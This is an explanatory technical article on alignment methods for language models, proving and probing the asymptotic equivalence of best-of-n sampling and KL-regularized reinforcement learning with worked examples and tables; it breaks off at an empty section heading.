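# The asymptotic equivalence of best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

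## What are best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning are two methods for steering a language model toward answers that people prefer. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the highest scorer, without changing the model. KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains the model further to raise the scores of its answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Researchers used both methods for some years before they knew of any mathematical relationship between them. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified model of text, the two methods become equivalent as answers grow long. Their rewards per token become equal, and the divergence per token between their output distributions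 shrinks to zero.

### The two models and the two methods

Both methods start from a reference model p, a language model that already writes fluent text, usually because its developers trained it on a large body of writing and then on examples of the task. It builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability p(y) of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. For a fixed prompt, the reference model therefore assigns a probability to every possible answer, and aligning it means moving probability toward the better ones.

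A second network, the reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and outputs r(y), a score for how good the answer is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. They then trained the reward model so that the difference between the two summaries' scores predicts the log odds of that choice. On this scale, a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgment.

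A toy case shows what best-of-n does with these two ingredients. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability under p | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The reference model's average reward is 0.7. Best-of-2 returns A only when both draws are A, which happens with probability 0.25. It returns C when at least one draw is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and it returns B with the remaining probability of 0.39. This raises the average reward to 1.11 without changing the model's weights.

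Reinforcement learning gets its improvement by training. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) and fed it, for each answer, the quantity

r(y) − β log[policy(y) / p(y)].

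An answer loses points as it becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how many.

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning use compute at different stages. Best-of-n needs no extra training of the language model, but every answer takes n generations and n calls to the reward model. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used n = 64 with their largest model, which browsed the web before answering questions. Reinforcement learning needs a training run, with hyperparameters to tune and several large networks in memory at once, but afterwards each answer takes a single generation. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, also point out that best-of-n needs only samples from the reference model, while KL-regularized reinforcement learning needs its probabilities.

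### Measuring drift

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new distribution q has moved from p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-2 in the toy case the three terms are 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = −0.173, 0.39 × log(0.39/0.3) = 0.102 and 0.36 × log(0.36/0.2) = 0.212, which add up to 0.141 nats. Single terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order matters too: swapping q and p here gives 0.150.

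One reason to limit the policy's drift from the reference model, even if the reward keeps rising, is to preserve qualities that the reward model does not check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable. Another reason is that the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, so a policy trained only to maximize the reward may exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues intended their penalty to guard against this and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

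### The best possible trade

All this suggests a clean mathematical problem. Fix a KL budget Δ, and among all distributions φ find the one that

maximizes E_φ[r(y)] subject to KL(φ‖p) ≤ Δ,

where E_φ means the average over answers drawn from φ. The version that PPO works with replaces the hard limit by a price, and maximizes E_φ[r(y)] − β KL(φ‖p).

The penalized version has an exact solution, and a short one. Write out both averages as a single sum:

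E_φ[r] − β KL(φ‖p) = −β Σ φ(y) log[ φ(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z be its sum, and let φ\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The expression then becomes

β log Z − β KL(φ‖φ\*).

The first term does not depend on φ, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when φ = φ\*, so φ\* is the unique optimum.

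With α = 1/β, this is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(α × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. It also solves the constrained problem when α is chosen so that the drift equals Δ. Any other distribution with drift at most Δ and higher expected reward would also score higher than φ\* on the penalized objective, which the derivation rules out.

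The number α controls how strongly the tilted distribution favors reward. At α = 0 it is the reference model. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against its competitors by e^α, so the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answer as α grows. In the toy case, α ≈ 0.648 gives a drift of 0.141 nats, the same as that of best-of-2. The tilted probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.277, 0.318 and 0.405, and the average reward is 1.128. Best-of-2 has an average reward of 1.11, with more probability on B and less on C.

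### What training reaches

φ\* is a mathematical object, and an actual training run may end up somewhere else. A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to list them and compute Z, so the policy samples answers, collects reward minus penalty, and updates, over and over. The derivation above also tells how much it costs to stop short: a policy's deficit in penalized reward equals β times its KL divergence from φ\*, a fact that appears as a lemma in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). Researchers who want the optimum itself for an experiment can approximate it without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes one such test, which draws 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model and reweights them by exp(α × reward).

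Some training runs do not target φ\*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO experiments, which left only PPO's own restraint on the size of each update to slow the policy's drift from the base model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that this procedure generally does not converge to the tilted distribution, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the reward term and the penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Undoing both changes restores the tilted distribution. Below,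 "the KL-regularized RL optimum" means φ\*, whether or not a given training run reaches it.

### What best-of-n returns, and how far it drifts

Best-of-n has an exact distribution as well. For an answer y, let F(y) be the chance that one sample from the reference model scores at most r(y), and F₋(y) the chance that it scores strictly less. All n samples score at most r(y) with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them fall strictly below with probability F₋(y)ⁿ. The top score equals r(y) in the first case but not the second, so if no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

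F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ.

For answer B in the toy case, that is 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, as before. The rewards affect this probability only through their order. If C scored 20 instead of 2, best-of-2 would produce the same distribution of answers, but the tilted distribution for a given α would change a great deal.

Getting from here to a drift in nats looks easy, and for several years the literature used a simple formula:

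KL(best-of-n‖p) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The drift of best-of-n sampling, measured as KL divergence from the original model, is log n − (n − 1)/n. Stiennon and colleagues stated this formula in a footnote, and Gao and colleagues used it to compute drift in their best-of-n experiments. The derivation assumes that each answer is so improbable that its rank can be treated as a continuous number u, spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The highest of n such numbers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives the formula. Drift therefore grows very slowly with n. It is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.2 at n = 64, 5.9 at n = 1,000, and about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

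Real answers are discrete, though, and some of them are likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, the reference model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n samples are 0, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, this probability approaches 1 and the divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.693 nats, while the value given by the formula keeps increasing.

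| n | Probability of returning 1 | True KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.99998 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The formula never underestimates the KL divergence, because an answer with substantial probability covers a whole stretch of ranks, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no answer has probability above some small number ε, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)ε. With n = 64 and no answer likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The formula is thus accurate when no single answer is likely and n is small enough that the same answer rarely turns up twice. Long essays usually meet this condition, but answers to prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" do not. When Beirami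 and colleagues tried prompts of this kind on Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

### The reward-KL curve

The reward-KL curve plots expected reward against KL divergence from the reference model, so both methods can be compared on the same chart. Varying n traces the curve for best-of-n, and varying β or stopping training at different moments traces one for a trained policy. A higher curve means more reward at the same KL divergence. The tilted distribution φ\* has the highest possible curve because, by definition, it has the most reward available at each KL budget. In the toy case, best-of-2 has an expected reward of 1.11, just under the maximum of 1.128 at the same KL divergence.

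Many studies put win rate on the vertical axis instead. This is the probability that an answer from the aligned model scores higher than one from the reference model, with ties counting half, so an unchanged model has a win rate of 50%. Win rate does not depend on the units of the reward. For best-of-n it cannot exceed n/(n + 1), because the n candidates and the reference model's answer are all draws from the same distribution, and without ties the reference model's answer has a one in n + 1 chance of being the best. Ties lower the win rate. Best-of-2 in the toy case has a win rate of 64%, against a limit of 67%, and in the coin example the win rate never rises above 75%.

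KL divergence, the horizontal axis, can be a misleading measure. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL divergence without any gain, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Studies that used the old formula for best-of-n also overestimated its KL divergence when repeated samples were common. They therefore plotted its curve too far to the right, and the true curve is at least as good as the one they drew.

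That last correction makes the empirical results more surprising, because best-of-n was already doing well. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Gao and colleagues, found that PPO drifted farther than best-of-n for comparable gains in reward, and human judges of WebGPT's answers favoured best-of-n over reinforcement learning. Imperfect training may explain why the trained policies did worse. But best-of-n selects outputs without using a KL term or p's probabilities, and it is not obvious why it should do well when reward is weighed against KL divergence. Yang and colleagues set out to explain this.

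## What does the equivalence theorem say, and how is it proved?

Yang and colleagues' explanation relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the reference model is memoryless, meaning it draws every token independently from the same distribution p. The second is that the reward adds up over tokens, so an answer y₁, …, y_m has reward r(y₁) + … + r(y_m). Real language models and reward models satisfy neither assumption. Under these assumptions, reordering an answer's tokens changes neither its probability nor its reward. The problem then involves only a finite vocabulary with a probability and a reward for each token, and it has an exact solution.

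Fix a KL budget of δ nats per token, or Δ = mδ for an answer of m tokens. Let φ\* be the KL-regularized RL optimum for that budget, and let π_n be the distribution of best-of-n answers when n = exp(mδ), rounded to a whole number. Yang and colleagues proved that

(1/m) KL(π_n‖φ\*) → 0 as m → ∞,

and that the expected rewards per token become equal in the same limit. The theorem does not cover win rate, which would be a poor way to compare the two methods here: against the reference model, both win almost every time once answers are long.

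The theorem requires the answer length m and the number of samples n to grow together. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as convergence to the optimal policy as n goes to infinity, which leaves out the length. If m stays fixed while n and the matching KL budget grow, both methods eventually return the highest-scoring answer every time, so their agreement is trivial.

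### The proof

Start with the optimum, which is the tilted distribution. Here the probability of an answer is a product over tokens and the reward is a sum, so the factor exp(α × reward) splits into one factor per token. After rescaling, φ\* draws every token independently from

φ_δ(y) = p(y) exp(α r(y)) / z,

where z is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. The optimum is therefore memoryless too. KL divergences of independent tokens add, so α is the value that makes KL(φ_δ‖p) equal to δ, and it does not depend on m. (This assumes that δ is small enough for the budget to bind. Beyond a certain point, the optimum already returns nothing but the best token.)

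Best-of-n stays within the same KL budget because its KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is no more than log n = mδ.

The heart of the proof is a count of which answers turn up among the n samples. Describe each sample by its token frequencies, the fraction of its m positions that each token fills. Sanov's theorem, a standard result in probability, gives the chance that m independent draws from p have frequencies close to some other distribution λ. To leading order, it is exp(−m KL(λ‖p)). Among exp(mδ) samples, the expected number with frequencies near λ is then about

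exp(m[δ − KL(λ‖p)]).

When m is large, this number is very large if KL(λ‖p) is below δ and close to zero if KL(λ‖p) is above δ. In the second case, an answer with frequencies λ almost certainly does not appear. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest reward among those that do appear. The reward per token depends only on the frequencies, so best-of-n picks the λ with the highest average reward among those with KL(λ‖p) ≤ δ. This is the reinforcement learning problem for a single token, and its unique solution is φ_δ.

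To make this rigorous, Yang and colleagues take each set of token frequencies away from φ_δ and bound the probability that the winning sample has those frequencies. With K tokens in the vocabulary, there are at most (m + 1)^K such sets, and the bounds are exponentially small, so their sum is also small. One inequality in the proof is too strong because it gives an exponentially small bound for a factor that tends to 1. The conclusion still holds when that bound is replaced with 1.

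The token frequencies of the best-of-n answer thus converge to φ_δ, and its reward per token converges to the optimum's. It remains to get from equal rewards to similar distributions, which is the job of the paper's Lemma 2. Recall that a policy's deficit in penalized reward equals β times its KL divergence from φ\*. Writing out that deficit for any policy π, with KL(φ\*‖p) = Δ, and multiplying by α = 1/β gives

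KL(π‖φ\*) = α(E_φ\*[r] − E_π[r]) − (Δ − KL(π‖p)).

A policy's divergence from the optimum φ\* equals α times its shortfall in reward, minus the unused part of the budget. A policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best reward therefore has a divergence of at most αε from φ\*. In the three-answer toy case, best-of-2 uses the whole budget and its reward falls short by 0.018, so its divergence from the optimum is 0.648 × 0.018, or about 0.012 nats.

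Lemma 2 requires neither assumption. Any alignment method with a nearly optimal reward-KL tradeoff must produce nearly the same distribution as φ\*. For best-of-n in the memoryless model, α is fixed and the shortfall per token tends to zero, so the divergence per token also tends to zero.

### A three-token example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a vocabulary of three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They write the reward of a token as log q(y) for a second distribution q, here (2/3, 1/9, 2/9). Any reward function can be put in this form by adding a constant to every token's reward so that the values exp(r) sum to 1, which affects neither method. Token 0 has the highest reward and is the least likely under the reference model.

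With δ = 0.11, α comes to about 0.71. For answers of ten tokens, n is exp(1.1), or about 3. Listing all 66 possible combinations of token counts gives the exact frequencies for best-of-3:

| | Token 0 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1.49 |
| Best-of-3, ten tokens | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 | −1.32 |
| KL-regularized RL optimum | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | −1.19 |

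Yang and colleagues describe the average frequencies of best-of-n as remarkably close to the optimum even for modest m and n. This overstates the match at ten tokens, where best-of-3 gains a little over half of the available reward. Its KL divergence is also at most log 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats, below the allowed 1.1. The gap shrinks as length increases. At 100 tokens, n is about 60,000, and a large-sample approximation puts the reward per token near −1.22, which corresponds to roughly nine-tenths of the possible gain.

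Even where the frequencies match, the optimum draws its tokens independently and best-of-n does not. The paper shows this with the same three tokens, answers of length two and n = 2. The best possible answer is 00. A single sample is 00 with probability 0.04, so best-of-2 returns it with probability 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784. Each token of a best-of-2 answer is 0 with probability 0.3344, so if the tokens were independent, 00 would appear with probability 0.3344² = 0.112.

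This is because best-of-n selects on the total score. An answer with a high-scoring first token can be selected even if its second token is mediocre, so a 0 in one position makes a 0 in the other less likely. The order of the tokens still does not matter, so 02 is exactly as likely as 20. Best-of-n introduces a weak dependence among all the positions, and the theorem implies that this dependence has almost no effect per token when answers are long.

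### What "per token" hides

Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length m, tends to zero. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's text that the divergence itself tends to zero. Under the theorem, the divergence may grow as long as it grows more slowly than m, and a short argument shows that it does grow, like half the logarithm of m.

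Both methods treat answers with equal rewards alike, because the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and best-of-n selects only by reward. Among answers with a given total reward, each method therefore samples in proportion to p, so the whole divergence between the two methods comes from their different distributions of total reward.

Under φ\*, the total reward is a sum of m independent terms, so its spread grows like √m. The reward of best-of-n varies much less. Near the best sample's reward, each additional point makes an answer about e^α times rarer under the reference model. If an average of one of the n samples exceeds a level L, then on average about e^−α samples exceed L + 1 and about e^α exceed L − 1. The best sample's reward therefore almost always lies within a few multiples of 1/α of L, however long the answers are. So best-of-n puts nearly all its probability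 in a band of constant width, where φ\* puts only a share of order 1/√m. The logarithm of the ratio of these shares is ½ log m plus a constant, which is the KL divergence to leading order.

The constant band is a known result about extreme values. *Maxima of log-correlated fields* (2021), a review of the largest values of random functions, gives the exact limit law for the maximum of many independent Gaussian variables. For exp(mδ) answers whose rewards have variance m, this law implies that the maximum has fluctuations of fixed size around a center about log m/(2α) below the optimum's average reward. Lemma 2 converts this shortfall into a divergence by multiplying it by α, which again gives ½ log m. For non-Gaussian rewards, the same factor of √m comes from the Bahadur–Rao theorem, a sharper estimate of the probability that an average of independent variables is unusually large. Andreanov,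 Barbieri and Martin state this theorem for use in physics in *Large deviations in spin-glass ground-state energies*.

In the three-token example, the approximation gives a total divergence of about 0.9 nats at 100 tokens, 2.1 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 10,000. Per token, these are 0.009, 0.002 and 0.0003 nats. The shrinking per-token divergence is consistent with the theorem, but the distributions over whole answers become more different as length grows. Someone who saw only the total reward of one very long answer could usually tell which method had produced it, by attributing a reward inside the narrow band to best-of-n and any other reward to the optimum.

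### Do the two methods share the same rare events?

Yang and colleagues proved a large deviation principle for φ\*, which describes how quickly answers with rewards far from typical become rare as answers get longer. The probability of a reward per token near t shrinks like exp(−m J(t)), where m is the answer length and J is the rate function. They conjectured at the end of the paper that best-of-n satisfies the same principle with the same rate function. No published test of the conjecture seems to exist, but a direct calculation indicates that it fails.

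Take the simplest case, in which each token's reward under the reference model is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting moves the mean to α and leaves the variance at 1, at a cost of α²/2 nats per token. The optimum's typical reward per token is therefore s = α = √(2δ). Its average over m tokens is Gaussian with mean s and variance 1/m, which gives the rate function

J(t) = (t − s)²/2.

For best-of-n, a reward per token above some t > s requires at least one of exp(ms²/2) samples to get there. Each sample does so with probability of about exp(−mt²/2), and multiplying by the number of samples gives a rate of

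(t² − s²)/2.

When t is below s, the best sample stays below t only if every sample does, although a great many would normally exceed t. The probability of this is roughly exp(−exp(m(s² − t²)/2)) for t between 0 and s, and even smaller for lower t. As m grows, this probability shrinks faster than exp(−mc) for any constant c, so the rate is infinite.

With s = 1 and m = 20, best-of-n draws about 22,000 samples. The optimum has a reward per token above 1.5 about 1.3% of the time, and below 0.5 equally often. For best-of-n, the probability of a reward per token above 1.5 is about 2 in 10 million, and the probability of one below 0.5 is about 10⁻¹²². Best-of-n therefore almost never produces the exceptionally good or bad answers that the optimum occasionally does.

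The mismatch also occurs with rewards that are not Gaussian. Let I(t) be the KL divergence from p of the tilted token distribution whose average reward is t. Above the typical reward s, the rate for best-of-n is I(t) − δ, while the formula that Yang and colleagues proved for the optimum gives I(t) − δ − α(t − s). The difference, α(t − s), is positive whenever the budget is positive. So the conjecture appears to fail under the paper's assumptions, with a finite vocabulary.

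The best-of-n half of this calculation agrees with results from probability theory and physics. Gantert and Höfelsauer (2018), in *Large deviations for the maximum of a branching random walk*, studied the largest of exponentially many independent random walks. They found the same rate above the typical value, with the logarithm of the walks' growth factor in place of δ, and an infinite rate below it when the number of walks cannot stay small. Vivo (2015), in *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables*, derived the Gaussian upper tail, which becomes (t² − s²)/2 after a change of units. Andreanov and colleagues describe both the exponential and the doubly exponential tail for a model of a disordered magnet whose 2^N energy levels are independent Gaussians.

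### Text with memory

Yang and colleagues hoped that others would remove the theorem's most artificial assumption, that the model is memoryless. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to Markov text, in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one. A state can hold the last several tokens, so this covers models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. The chain must be able to reach any state from any other, must not be locked into a fixed cycle, and must start from its long-run distribution. The reward is a sum over adjacent pairs of states, r(y₀, y₁) + r(y₁, y₂) + ⋯, which can include, for example, a penalty for repetition. With n = exp(mδ), the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimum again tends to zero.

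In the memoryless case, tilting reweights each token by its own reward. In a Markov chain, a token with a high reward may lead to a state from which only poor continuations are likely, so the optimal policy must also account for what can follow each transition. Balasundaram and Rameshwar multiply every transition probability P_ab by exp(β r_ab), where β plays the role of α. To make the rows of the resulting matrix sum to 1 again, they correct each entry with a factor that sums the tilted value of all possible continuations. This factor depends on how many tokens remain, so the optimal policy's transition probabilities change as the end of the answer approaches. Far from the end, they approach fixed values.

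The count of samples then runs as before, with the frequencies of transitions in place of the frequencies of tokens and a version of Sanov's theorem for Markov chains. The transition frequencies must be consistent, since a chain has to leave each state about as often as it enters it. The constant z of the memoryless proof gives way to λ, the largest eigenvalue of the tilted matrix, which is the factor by which the total tilted weight of all answers grows with each extra token. The reward per token of best-of-n converges to some value s_δ, and the divergence per token converges to

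δ − β s_δ + log λ.

The three terms come from best-of-n's divergence from the reference model, its reward, and the constant that rescales the optimum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that they sum to zero, because the optimum has the same reward per token as best-of-n and uses the whole budget.

A language model with a limited context window is formally a Markov chain of this kind if each state records everything in the window. But the number of states is then enormous, and the theorem concerns answers long enough for the frequencies of transitions between those states to stabilize. No real answer is close to that long. The assumption about rewards is also still restrictive, because a score for whether a proof is correct, or whether a summary covers an article's main point, does not generally break up into contributions from neighboring pieces of text.

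## How close are the two methods in practice, and does this explain best-of-n's success?

In the theorem, the number of samples n grows exponentially with the length of the answer. At δ = 0.11, the KL budget in the three-token example, n is about 60,000 for 100 tokens and about 8 × 10²³ for 500. In practice, people fix n, usually below 1,000, regardless of answer length. With n = 64 and 500 tokens, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most (log 64)/500, or about 0.008, nats per token, and this bound shrinks as answers get longer. Practice therefore doesn't approach the theorem's limit, and the closeness of the two methods at a fixed n has to be calculated separately.

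### The cost of length

Even with a better selection rule, the number of samples needed would still grow exponentially with the drift from the reference model. Any rule that returns one of n independent samples gives each answer at most n times its reference probability, because the answer has to be among the samples. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most log n, so a drift of mδ nats takes at least exp(mδ) samples.

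In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) relate the number of samples needed to the gain in reward. They give each token a reward between 0 and 1 and score an answer by the average over its m independent tokens. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, a sample beats the mean score by at least ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). Best-of-n therefore needs at least exp(2mε²) samples for the expected number of such answers to reach one. For a gain of 0.1, this minimum is about 7 samples at 100 tokens, 22,000 at 500 and nearly 500 million at 1,000.

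Selecting token by token requires far less sampling than selecting among complete answers. Suppose that half of the reference model's tokens are good (reward 1) and half are bad (reward 0). Drawing two candidates for each position and keeping the better one makes three quarters of the tokens good on average, whatever the answer's length. For 100 tokens this takes 200 draws, whereas only about one in 3.5 million complete answers from the reference model has 75 or more good tokens. In this example, token-by-token selection also matches the KL-regularized RL optimum exactly, because with only two reward values any shift toward the good tokens is an exponential tilt.

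Selecting token by token requires the reward model to score every candidate token, which takes a lot of compute, and many reward models can score only finished answers. Selecting among blocks of several tokens is a compromise. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar reward-KL tradeoffs with a tenth of the samples.

### Best-of-n at a fixed n

We now hold n fixed and consider long answers. If rewards add up over tokens, the total reward of a sample is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The calculation below depends only on the distribution of rewards, so it also applies to any reward model whose scores on the reference model's answers are roughly Gaussian.

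Measure gains in standard deviations of the reference model's reward. Best-of-n gains the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian variables. The optimum gains √(2K) for a KL divergence of K nats, as in the Gaussian example of the previous section. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* contains a short proof that no policy can gain more than this when rewards are Gaussian. Setting K to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is accurate here because long answers hardly ever repeat, gives this comparison:

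| n | KL from reference model (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Largest possible gain | Share of the possible gain | KL from the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% | 0.67 |

Best-of-n thus gets more than 90% of the available reward with four samples. The theorem implies that this share tends to 100%, but the two methods already mostly agree at small n, for a reason that has little to do with exponentially many samples.

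By Lemma 2, the last column is α times the shortfall in reward. It grows even as the share improves, but very slowly, roughly as ½ log log n. The divergence reaches 1 nat only at about a million samples. This is the same growth as the ½ log m in the previous section, because log n = mδ there.

These figures are for a single prompt. When many prompts share a KL budget, best-of-n falls a little further short of the optimum, because it uses about the same KL divergence on every prompt while the optimum uses more where rewards vary more. If the standard deviation of the reward is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, dividing the KL budget unevenly in this way multiplies the gain by √5/2, so best-of-n misses a further 11% of the possible gain.

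### When the match is exact and when it fails

How closely the two methods match depends on the shape of the reward distribution. As before, let u be an answer's rank, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(αr). The two factors are equal if αr is (n − 1) log u plus a constant. Since u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, −log u has an exponential distribution.

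Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, when no two answers tie, best-of-n equals the optimum if and only if the reward has a maximum and the shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. Most answers must then score close to the maximum, with progressively fewer at lower scores. If the methods match exactly for one n above 1, they match for every n, with α growing in proportion to n − 1. An exact match requires a continuum of rewards, so a finite list of answers can only approximate it. For d equally likely answers with rewards chosen to approximate the exponential distribution, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that the divergence between the methods is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is less than 0.00002 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

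The two methods can match poorly when there are few possible answers and one of them is rare but excellent. Verdun and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose probabilities under the reference model are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The reference model's average reward is 0.086.

| n | Reward of best-of-n | Best reward at the same KL | Share of the possible gain | KL from the optimum (nats) |
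|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.239 | 0.318 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.419 | 0.534 | 74% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 99% | 0.06 |

Best-of-4 puts half of its probability on the mediocre middle answer, which usually wins when the excellent one is not among the samples. The optimum keeps the middle answer near its original probability of 0.2 and moves probability from the worst answer to the best. Best-of-n cannot do this because it uses only the order of the rewards, so it ignores how much better the top answer is than the next one, here five times as good. Once n is about 50, the excellent answer is nearly always among the samples and the problem disappears.

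Yang and colleagues studied typical cases by generating the reference distribution and the rewards at random. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Having many outcomes cannot fully explain the small divergence, since the Gaussian case has infinitely many outcomes and still gives 0.67 nats at n = 1,000.

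How the random rewards were generated may matter more. The rewards are again log q(y) for a distribution q, and a random q is often generated by drawing numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and dividing them by their sum. The logarithms of such numbers fall below their upper limit by exponentially distributed amounts, which is the condition for an exact match. If the trials used this method, they tested close to the most favourable case.

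### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced, draws n samples as best-of-n does, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(α × reward). With α = 0 it returns an ordinary sample, and as α grows it approaches best-of-n. For any reward distribution and any fixed α, its output distribution approaches the optimal tilted distribution φ\* as n increases. In the three-answer example, it stays close to the optimal reward-KL curve at values of n where ordinary best-of-n is well below the curve.

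Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining error by

KL(φ\*‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + v/n),

where v is the variance of exp(αr) under the reference model, divided by the square of its mean. The error is thus at most of order 1/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(α/2)/n. That is 1.4/n for α = 2 but about 5,500/n for α = 10, so strong tilts need many samples. Long answers remain costly too, since the limit of log n nats applies to soft selection as well.

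The paper also argues that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but this appears to be wrong. Its own test case has two outcomes with rewards 0 and 1. If they are equally likely and e^α = 3, direct calculation gives divergences of 0.131, 0.035, 0.0077 and 0.0017 nats for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each doubling of n cuts the divergence by a factor of about four, which suggests a rate of 1/n². This rate is expected because soft best-of-n gets each answer's probability wrong by a relative amount of order 1/n, and KL divergence grows with the square of small errors.

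### Win rate

Best-of-n does even better when measured by win rate instead of expected reward. Without ties, an answer at rank u beats a new sample from the reference model with probability u. Win rate is therefore an expected reward with rank as the reward, and the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(αu).

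Best-of-4 has a win rate of 80.0%, and the highest possible at the same KL divergence is 80.4%. The gap is just under one percentage point at n = 2 and less than a ten-thousandth of a point at n = 100. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n is essentially what reinforcement learning would produce after a particular increasing transformation of the reward. The transformed reward is log u, where u is a response's rank, scaled from 0 to 1. The gap is small because log u is nearly u − 1 close to the top, where best-of-n puts most of its probability, so tilting by either gives almost the same distribution.

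Ties weaken the result only slightly in an example from Beirami and colleagues. The example has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-4 wins 71.7% of the time and the optimum wins 72.4% of the time, although best-of-4 returns the middle answer 65% of the time and the optimum returns it 55% of the time.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that, among algorithms that can only sample from the reference model and evaluate the samples, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor but is not optimal for expected reward.

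### What experiments show

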